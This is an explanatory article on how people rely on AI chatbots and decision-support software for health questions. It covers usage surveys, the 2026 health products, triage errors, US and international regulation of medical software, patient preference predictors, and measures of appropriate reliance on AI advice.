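# Relying on AI in health decisions: information, advice and substitution

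## How people use AI for health questions

People ask AI systems what their symptoms mean, whether to see a doctor, and what treatment to take. Doctors and nurses also ask them about research, drugs, and particular patients. Most of the public use is through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. This is the company's own count, and it includes requests for a healthier routine as well as questions about chest pain.

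### The tools

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Users can phrase a question however they like, then add details or argue with the answer. The model generates a new answer each time, so two people who describe the same pain differently may get different advice.

A symptom checker is an older and narrower kind of program than a chatbot. It asks the user set questions, such as where it hurts, when it started and whether they have a fever, then gives a list of possible causes, a recommended level of care, or both. In the classic design, its makers decide beforehand what it can ask and conclude. This makes it easier to test than a chatbot but less useful for problems they didn't anticipate.

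Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. One example is the warning on a doctor's screen that a new prescription interacts badly with a drug the patient already takes. Unlike a member of the public at home, the person reading the warning has medical training and usually has the patient's record open.

Clinicians also use AI. OpenAI sells a separate product to health organisations, and in November 2026 it added software agents that operate other healthcare programs (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Over 80% of the physicians who answered an American Medical Association survey use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. They use it mostly for paperwork, though nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care. Using AI for decisions about patients is rarer, at least in Britain. King's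 College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of general practitioners, the family doctors whom British patients normally see first. In that survey, 28% used AI in their clinical practice, including for administration, and 8% used it for clinical decisions.

### The health products of 2026

For the public, the main change in 2026 was that large technology companies began to offer chatbots built specifically for health. OpenAI was the first, launching ChatGPT Health on 7 January. Users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health to a separate space inside ChatGPT, so that the answer to a question about cholesterol would draw on their own blood tests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists the intended uses as understanding test results, preparing for appointments, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance.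 It describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI first opened ChatGPT's health feature to a small group from a waiting list. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the space designed for them, because health questions came up in the middle of other things, such as planning meals. So when OpenAI opened the feature to adults across the United States on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT, it let the chatbot draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI said ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. The feature reached Mac and Android in November, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

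Microsoft announced its own version, Copilot Health, on 12 March, which also gathers a user's records, lab results and wearable data in one place. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) argue that most people already have enough information and need help making sense of it. They present the product as a way to prepare for a doctor's appointment, and state that it doesn't replace the doctor and isn't intended to diagnose or treat. They also describe it as a step towards "medical superintelligence", meaning a system with the breadth of a general physician and the depth of a specialist, which is an odd ambition for a product that isn't intended to diagnose.

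Microsoft's help page *About Copilot Health* contains a similar tension. It repeats that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but it also suggests that users ask what their symptoms might mean and "what kind of care to look for". A nurse who answers those questions at the door of an emergency department is doing triage, which is skilled clinical work.

### Triage and its errors

Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need care. Suppose a student is alone in her room at eleven at night with a headache worse than any she has had before. It came on within seconds and hasn't eased after half an hour. She could go to bed and see how she feels in the morning, book a routine appointment for next week, or call an ambulance, and she asks a chatbot what to do.

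The level of care she chooses is called the disposition. The usual scale runs from self-care through a routine appointment, urgent care and the emergency department to an ambulance. For this student the right disposition is an ambulance, because an extremely painful headache that starts suddenly and does not go away can be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a rare type of stroke that causes bleeding on the brain. In *Subarachnoid haemorrhage*, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tells people with such a headache to call the emergency number at once.

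She may not have a haemorrhage, but calling an ambulance was still right because nobody can rule one out from her bedroom and a wrong guess could kill her. A disposition can therefore be right when the diagnosis is unknown, or even when the first guess at it is wrong. A chatbot could also list haemorrhage as a possible cause and still give the wrong disposition by telling her to see how things are tomorrow.

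That last answer would be under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent. If her flatmate had a dull headache that built up over an afternoon at a screen and was already fading after a glass of water, sending him an ambulance would be over-triage. He would have a frightening and perhaps expensive night, and the crew would be unavailable to someone else who needed it.

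Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, so readers can learn very little about a system from one error rate alone. In a set of 100 cases that includes 10 emergencies, a program that always answers "ambulance" will under-triage none of them but over-triage the other 90, while a program that always answers "rest" will over-triage nobody but miss all 10 emergencies. For the student, under-triage is plainly the worse mistake, but how many needless ambulances are acceptable to catch one haemorrhage depends on values and resources as well as medicine.

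Researchers often measure such errors with vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed right answer. A vignette based on the student's story would give her age, the sudden onset, the severity and the half hour without relief, and a panel of doctors would agree beforehand that the right answer is "ambulance". Researchers can then give the same vignette to a chatbot, a symptom checker and a hundred members of the public, and check which answers are correct.

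This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes part of the problem. Whoever wrote the vignette knew that "sudden" mattered and included it. A real student may type only that her head is killing her and she has an exam tomorrow. The important fact then reaches the chatbot only if she thinks to mention it or the chatbot asks.

### Who asks, and why

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Its report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% of adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Nearly all of these people gave more than one reason.

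Pew put the eight questions only to people who use chatbots, who are 51% of adults. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which holds the questionnaire results, gives percentages of that group, while Kikuchi and colleagues give percentages of all adults. The two are easy to mix up. For example, half of chatbot users, or a quarter of all adults, use chatbots to find out what's causing symptoms.

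| Reason for using a chatbot | % of all US adults | % of chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To get health information quickly | 28 | 55 |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25 | 50 |
| To get information about treatments | 22 | 44 |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22 | 43 |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22 | 42 |
| To help understand lab results | 20 | 39 |
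| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 18 | 35 |
| To help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15 | 29 |

Some of these uses fit what OpenAI and Microsoft say their health products are for. Understanding a lab result or a doctor's diagnosis comes after a clinician has been involved, and the chatbot's job is to explain. Finding the cause of symptoms is different. It is diagnosis in all but name, and it is the second most common reason on the list. (Pew asked about chatbots in general, so most of these answers probably concern the ordinary versions and not the new health products.)

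The 15% who ask outright for help deciding whether to see a doctor make up a bit over two-fifths of those who use chatbots for health. The number who get an answer to that question must be higher, because some get it without asking. If a student asks only what is causing her headache and the chatbot replies "most likely tension", she will also take this to mean that she needn't call anyone.

Kikuchi and colleagues report that the use of chatbots for health falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64, and 17% of those 65 and over. Older people, who tend to have the most illness, are therefore the least likely to use chatbots for health. Use rises with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 33% of middle-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults. It is also higher among college graduates (44%) than among people who stopped at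 high school (23%).

The groups that use chatbots more for health questions also use them more for everything else, as Kikuchi and colleagues point out, and this may explain much of the income gap. The gap may still be surprising, because low cost is one of the more common reasons people give, and poorer people might be expected to rely most on a free substitute for a doctor. The evidence on insurance is less clear. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, 11% of uninsured Americans turned to chatbots for health information often or extremely often, compared with 7% of the insured, and a difference remained after Pew accounted for age and income. The health policy organisation KFF found no difference by insurance in whether people had used AI for physical health advice in the past year. These findings could both be true if lack of insurance changes how often people ask but has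 little effect on whether they ever do.

Surveys outside the United States suggest that Americans are not unusual. In the closest match, a German survey of 1,145 people aged 16 and over, Bitkom (2025), the trade association of Germany's digital industry, found that 45% had asked a chatbot about symptoms or general health matters. Bitkom's members have an interest in high numbers, and its question was broader than Pew's eight reasons. The 45% also includes the 18% of respondents who do this only rarely. Without them the figure is 27%, close to the 22% of Americans who told Pew in October 2025 that they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

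King's College London surveyed 2,093 adults in Britain in March 2026 and asked those who had used a chatbot for health to pick their top three reasons. Convenience and curiosity were the most common, and 39% said they were unsure whether their concern was serious enough to contact a GP. A quarter of all adults surveyed had asked a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 15% had done so instead. Respondents could choose both answers, so the two figures can't be added together.

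### Whether the answers satisfy

Most Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful, with 47% calling it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. They are warier about sharing their own health information with a chatbot. While 29% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. This matters for the new products, whose main selling point is access to the user's records.

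In Pew's October 2025 survey, only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate, compared with 65% of those who got information from healthcare providers, Healthcare Dive reported. Among frequent chatbot users, 45% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used chatbots sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

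The helpfulness and accuracy ratings come from different surveys eight months apart, so the gap between them deserves some caution. Still, someone could hold both opinions, because a quick, clear and free answer can help even a reader who doubts parts of it. Neither rating measures whether the answers were right, because most users have no way to check. If a chatbot tells the student's flatmate to rest and his headache goes away, he will remember the advice as good, even if the headache was a warning sign and he was lucky.

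A third of American adults take health questions to chatbots, for purposes that range from looking up a word to deciding whether to get help, and many of them doubt the accuracy of the answers. A student with a sudden headache could ask a chatbot what the symptom can mean and decide for herself what to do. She could also ask what she should do and weigh the reply, or simply do whatever the chatbot tells her. These options raise the question of how much of the judgement a person should hand over, and for which decisions.

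## Supplying information, advising and substituting

Suppose a patient with weak kidneys needs a repeat prescription for a drug that the kidneys clear. One program shows her doctor the latest kidney test beside the dosing table. Another recommends half the usual dose and waits for the doctor's decision. A third works out the dose, renews the prescription and sends it to the pharmacy. All three might run on the same model and lead to the same dose, but the first supplies information, the second advises and the third substitutes for the doctor.

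In the information role, a system supplies or explains facts, and a person weighs them and decides. In the advisory role, it recommends a course of action for a particular case, and a person decides. In the substitute role, its output determines what happens without a clinician judging the case first.

| Role | Who makes the last judgement? | Can that person examine the reasons? | What happens if nobody intervenes? |
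| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The doctor or patient | Yes, by checking the facts elsewhere | Nothing |
| Advisory | The doctor or patient | Only if the system shows what its recommendation rests on | Nothing, and the recommendation waits |
| Substitute | The system | Nobody examines them beforehand | The action goes ahead |

What happens if nobody intervenes is the easiest question to settle by observation. If the doctor falls ill for a week, the patient gets no pills from the first two programs, but the third still sends them. Even if the doctor audits the third program's prescriptions every Friday, the program isn't an adviser, because the patient has already taken the pills by then.

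### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers faced the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The program that fetches the kidney test automates the first stage and leaves the rest to the doctor, while the one that sends the prescription automates all four.

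The three engineers used a ten-level scale for selecting decisions. They didn't design it for medicine, but the three roles fit on it fairly well.

| Level | What the computer does | Closest role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Information |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisory |
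| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Substitute |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Substitute |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Substitute |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Substitute |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Substitute |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If a doctor is away from her desk, nothing goes through at level 5, but everything does at level 6. Level 6 is still borderline, because a doctor who looks in time judges the case before anything happens.

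The scale works less well for patients because it describes what designers built a machine to do and assumes a trained operator, such as a pilot. A chatbot that can only write text never goes above level 4, even if the student with the sudden headache does exactly what it tells her. For her, how much she relies on the answer matters more than what the software can carry out.

### The regulators' grid

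The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sorts medical software by its purpose and by the patient's condition. Its framework, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), distinguishes three purposes:

- **Informing clinical management** means that the output won't trigger an immediate or near-term action. A program that lists the treatment options for a disease does this.
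- **Driving clinical management** means that the output guides the next test or treatment. This includes aids to diagnosis and, explicitly, triage.
- **Treating or diagnosing** means that someone will use the output to take an immediate or near-term action.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if accurate diagnosis or treatment matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm, but there is normally time to notice a mistake. In non-serious conditions, accuracy is important but less depends on it. The Forum combines purpose and condition into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

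| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

In the Forum's examples, software that analyses brain images in acute stroke is in category IV, because doctors use it to choose between treatments within minutes and the wrong one could kill the patient. An insulin calculator, which works out a diabetic patient's dose from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise, is in category II because it aids the treatment of a serious condition. Software that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later is in category I.

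IMDRF adds in a note that a serious condition should count as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. The insulin calculator would therefore move up to the higher-risk category III if a patient used it without that support.

A product that covers several conditions takes the category of the most serious one. A symptom checker sold to triage everything from colds to strokes would therefore be in category III. If its maker sold it only for reading about possible causes, it would drop to category II, even though a frightened user might see the same words on the screen.

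The grid's columns classify software by what its output is for and how soon someone will act on it, not by which of the three roles it plays. Stroke software is therefore in the highest category even when a doctor reads its output and makes the decision. The transparency of the software's inputs doesn't affect the category, and the Forum treats it as a separate matter for the maker. The Forum describes the grid as a common vocabulary, not a legal classification. IMDRF (2025) builds on the grid with guidance on software features that create particular risks.

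### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the possibility of checking the software's reasons can decide whether it counts as a medical device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

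1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
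4. It lets that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't "rely primarily" on them.

The FDA takes "supports" to mean that the software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it. To make independent review possible, it recommends that makers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. This standard is hard for an LLM to meet, since it can produce persuasive reasons for almost any answer. A doctor needs something she can check, such as a dated guideline or a published trial, and an explanation of how it applies to the patient.

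Until 2026, software that gave the doctor a single recommendation didn't qualify for exemption from the FDA's device rules, because a single answer looked like an instruction rather than a set of options to choose from. Where only one treatment made sense, a maker might have had to add options that no sensible doctor would pick. In revised guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

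Such a program still fails the legal test, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has only one reasonable option, but under this policy the program's maker has to decide that before any doctor sees the case.

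The other main change concerns urgency. The FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for industry, that time pressure no longer counts against the claim that software merely supports a professional, but still counts against the claim that the professional can review the software's reasons. Urgent software therefore remains a device, though for a different reason. The FDA will leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the same program predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. It will also leave alone a program that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for sudden back pain after an injury.

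The FDA bases this distinction on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A doctor can follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency argues that both errors become more likely in an emergency, when doctors have too little time to consider anything else. On this view, a doctor with thirty seconds can't independently review the software's reasons, even if it displays them all.

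Lawyers who follow the FDA disagree somewhat about how much it conceded. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes an approach that is largely unchanged except for a softer position on single recommendations. The National Law Review points out that the FDA loosened positions it had defended only a year earlier, when it turned down a petition against the old guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the changes were large enough to make issuing them without public comment unusual. Covington's reading best fits the FDA's examples, in which software that analyzes scans or warns of sepsis is still a device.

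The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. Congress wrote it for recommendations to a "health care professional", which the FDA takes to mean someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is therefore a device. The exemption makes sense only if someone can compare the recommendation with their own medical judgement, and the student with the headache has none. However, the FDA says it supports wider public access to decision support, and under other policies it doesn't police some of this software because it considers the risks low.

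### Declared roles and roles in use

These rules start with what the maker intends the software to do. IMDRF looks for that intention in the maker's specifications, instructions and other product information, and the American conditions also concern intended use. OpenAI and Microsoft say that their health products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the role these products play in practice depends on what people do with the answers.

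PBS reported on an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks. When she has a health problem, she often asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether it is worth missing work to see a doctor or she can wait and keep an eye on it. She is using them for triage, regardless of what a help page states.

If a chatbot wrongly tells her to see a doctor, she loses an afternoon and the doctor corrects the error, but if it wrongly tells her to wait, she doesn't see the doctor who would have corrected it. Asking what happens if nobody intervenes is also less useful here than it was for the prescription, because when the advice is to wait, she follows it by doing nothing.

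A 62-year-old man pastes his blood count into a chatbot. The chatbot supplies information when it tells him that haemoglobin carries oxygen, that his level is 12.6 grams per decilitre and that the laboratory's normal range starts at 13. It gives advice when it adds that the result is slightly low but nothing to worry about, because it is then weighing the facts of his case for him and recommending that he do nothing. This may also be bad advice, since mild anaemia in a man of his age can come from slow bleeding in the bowel.

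Whether a chatbot is supplying information or substituting its own judgement depends on more than its words. If a user's doctor has already reviewed a lab result and written "no action needed", a chatbot that tells the user there is nothing to worry about is only passing on the doctor's judgement. Otherwise, the chatbot is making the judgement itself. A useful test is whether the user still has anything to weigh after reading the answer. Many explanations of lab results fail this test because their last line makes the judgement for the user.

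A family doctor has forty repeat prescriptions to approve before she can go home. The software recommends a dose for each, and she clicks "approve" forty times in four minutes. Formally, this is level 5 on the engineers' scale and clearly advisory, because no prescription is issued without her approval.

Speed alone doesn't show that she has handed over the decision, because an experienced doctor can recognise an ordinary dose at a glance. The software is advising her if she would have caught a tenfold overdose in the twenty-third prescription. If she would have missed it and signed, the software is substituting for her. Nobody can tell from her signature which role the software played, and it would take experiments to find out whether clinicians do catch such errors.

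The FDA's conditions deal with only part of this problem. They cover whether the software lets a professional review its reasons and whether the decision is urgent. Repeat prescriptions aren't medically urgent, so the software could meet them. But the doctor is in a hurry because of her workload, which the software's maker doesn't control and may not know about.

A chatbot can be someone's only source of care. For example, a woman who has no doctor and can't afford to see one asks a chatbot about her cough every few days. It ends each answer by recommending that she consult a healthcare provider, which she can't do, so she follows the rest of its advice.

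She can reject the advice, and if she compares it with other sources and decides for herself, the chatbot is still an adviser. If she simply follows the advice, the chatbot is a substitute, because its output determines what happens and no clinician judges the case. Either way, she has no trained person to catch a mistake, so the risk is close to that of a substitute even when the chatbot is only advising, and the reminder to see a doctor does little to reduce it. IMDRF likewise raises the category for lay people who have no professional support.

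### Speaking for the patient

In all these cases the system takes over some of a clinician's work. Medical decisions also depend on the patient's wishes, which clinicians can't supply. Two patients with the same lung failure can reasonably choose differently between going on a ventilator and dying at home. When a patient is unconscious or confused and has left no instructions, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made.

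Surrogates often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices in hypothetical situations with their surrogates' guesses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want, find how the answers vary with characteristics such as age and sex, and use those patterns to predict what a particular patient would choose. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would train an LLM on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on records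 of earlier treatment decisions.

One objection to predicting a patient's wishes from other people's answers is that it treats the patient as a member of a group. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares such predictions with a familiar problem in law. If 80% of the people in a stadium got in without paying, any given spectator probably owes money, yet most people would think it wrong for a court to fine one of them on that basis alone. Sharadin argues that anyone troubled by the court case should also be troubled by a predictor that infers a woman's wishes from her age and sex.

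Critics also object that the predictor ignores the patient's reasons. A man might refuse a ventilator because of how his brother died, and predicting his refusal from his age and postcode, even correctly, doesn't respect that reason. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler (2022) replied in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* that such concerns don't justify rejecting the predictor. They have a point, at least where the alternative is a distant relative who doesn't know about the brother either. Earp and colleagues' version might find the reason in the man's emails, but it would need access to his private writing, and he may have changed his mind since.

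Some patients would prefer their wife to decide even if a program could guess their wishes more accurately, because they trust her or want her to have a say. For them, accurate prediction is only part of the purpose of having a surrogate.

These objections are much weaker if the wife sees the prediction and remains free to reject it, because the prediction is then only advice. If a hospital acts directly on the prediction, that prediction replaces the patient's voice. Having a doctor approve the treatment doesn't fix this, since the doctor knows about lungs, not about what this man wanted. Mistakes are also harder to discover, because a patient who dies without waking can't tell anyone that the prediction was wrong, whereas a wrong diagnosis often becomes clear in time.

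### Which roles the public accepts

Americans distinguish between AI that works under review and AI that works alone. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on the same June survey that Pew used to study health chatbots. Respondents said whether they were open to AI doing each of eight healthcare tasks alone, with a final review by a human, or not at all.

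Using AI to translate for patients had the most support. Of those surveyed, 52% were open to AI translation with human review and another 26% to AI doing it alone, while 12% wanted no AI involvement. About half or more were open to AI analysing and explaining medical scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the work. Few were open to AI making diagnoses on its own. Decisions on insurance claims had the least support, with 46% wanting no AI involvement and only 5% open to AI deciding alone.

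Yam and colleagues conclude that openness to AI depends on what is at stake. That explains much of the pattern but probably not all of it. A mistranslated allergy can kill a patient, yet a quarter of Americans would let AI translate unsupervised. A wrongly refused insurance claim is serious too, but people can usually appeal it. People may also dislike AI in insurance because they suspect the insurer would use it to pay out less. If so, their answers reflect whose interests they think the system serves as well as how much it decides.

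Some people remain uncomfortable with AI even when a human reviews its output. When asked about their own doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% of Americans were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Attitudes also vary by income. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, alone or with human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

Few people would accept a diagnosis from AI alone, yet a quarter of adults ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms and read answers that no clinician has reviewed. Some of them may be among the few who would accept such a diagnosis. Others probably think of the chatbot as a source of information and don't consider its answer a diagnosis.

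## What appropriate reliance is and how it is measured

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Someone who would never accept a diagnosis from a chatbot may still stay at home because a chatbot told him his cough wasn't serious. Since reliance is a behaviour, researchers can observe it without asking people how they feel.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A nurse who trusts a dosing program may still not use it if the ward is full and opening it takes two minutes. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. A woman with no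 doctor may follow a chatbot's advice because she has nobody else to ask.

Questionnaires are a weak guide to how much people act on AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

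Lee and See also distinguish three ways trust can fail to fit a system. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low for what the system can do. It can have poor resolution, meaning it barely changes when the system gets much better or worse. Or it can lack specificity, as when a user sees a chatbot explain a lab term well and trusts it just as much to judge her chest pain.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the older terms for behaviour towards automation in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could help, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse occurs when managers and designers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result, as when a hospital installs a sepsis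 warning system and then cuts the nurses who would check its warnings.

A single figure for reliance can also hide two different behaviours. In research on warning systems, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance in a narrow sense (not acting because no warning has come). Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" for both, but the appropriate level of each can be very different. If a chatbot sends nearly everyone to a doctor and almost never misses a serious case, its advice to stay at home is much more informative than its advice to see a doctor.

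### Answering twice

Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't measure reliance, because they may have held the same opinion already. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a design borrowed from research on human advisers. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again.

The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the other four.

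Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with the person wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person stands firm ÷ all cases with the person right and the AI wrong

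Both measures run from 0 to 1. Someone who scores 1 on both follows the AI's advice whenever it would correct her mistake and ignores it whenever it would mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this in practice, partly because some of a system's errors have no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

Suppose a woman answers the yes-or-no question "Does this patient need to see a doctor today?" for 1,000 cases. Her first answer is right in 500 cases and the AI's is right in 800, and their errors are independent.

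| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman right at first | 400 | 100 |
| Woman wrong at first | 400 | 100 |

She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. In the 400 cases where she is wrong and the AI is right, she switches in 240, so her RAIR is 0.60. In the 100 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, she keeps her answer in 30, so her RSR is 0.30. Including the 400 cases where both are right, she finishes with 400 + 240 + 30 = 670 right answers out of 1,000, or 67%.

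Her score of 67% is 17 points higher than she would have scored alone, but 13 points lower than the 80% she would have scored by copying the AI every time. If she had followed the AI whenever it was right and kept her own answer whenever it was wrong, she would have scored 90%. She would still have got the last 100 cases wrong, because she and the AI make the same mistake in them.

She over-relies and under-relies at once. She gave up a right answer in 70 cases and clung to a wrong one in 160. The two errors don't weigh the same, as a formula for her final accuracy shows:

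Accuracy = 0.40 + 0.40 × RAIR + 0.10 × RSR

If she copies every answer from the AI, her RSR falls to zero, the worst possible score for over-reliance, but her accuracy rises to 80%. To exceed 80% while keeping her own answer only 30 times, she would have to accept the AI's correction in more than 370 of the 400 cases where she needs it. A campaign to make her more sceptical could easily improve her RSR but leave her with more wrong answers.

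She follows the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and in 70% of those where it is wrong, so she is slightly worse than chance at judging when to follow it. If she had followed it just as often but at random, her final accuracy would have been about 69%.

The assumption of independent errors also overstates how well she would do, because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people. If she had been wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, even perfect discrimination would have given her only 80%, the same as the AI alone.

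Real experiments have produced similar tensions. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict had an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. Another group also saw highlights on the words that influenced the verdict, and had a higher RAIR (39%) and about the same RSR (69%). Accuracy rose by about two and a half percentage points with highlights and fell by about one and a half without them.

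Schemmer and colleagues say the 30% shows severe under-reliance. But they had chosen the 16 reviews so that the AI, normally right 86% of the time, was wrong on half of them. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so those who couldn't tell good advice from bad had nothing to gain by copying the AI. Whether a low RAIR is a mistake therefore depends on how accurate the AI's advice is.

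In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used the same two ratios for a medical task. They asked 46 lay people to decide from ten symptoms, with an AI's help, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed version made it harder for people to match their reliance to the AI's performance, while the balanced one helped them improve over time.

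Raising one ratio often lowers the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised people's RAIR compared with explanations that only listed important features, but lowered their RSR compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (38%) as without (40%). The overall figure rose because the explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more, and the AI was right often enough for this to help.

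Nor do researchers agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and ten that used an older one, which also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The older method would record the woman above as accepting 170 of the AI's 200 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 85%. Schemmer and colleagues' method gives 70 out of 100. Anyone who compares rates of over-reliance across studies needs to know which denominator they use. (The two remaining experiments ask whether the AI's influence did good or harm overall.)

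### What the mistakes cost

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat the person as choosing between her own first answer and the AI's. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI, here 310 out of 500, or 62%. To judge what she could have achieved, they compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

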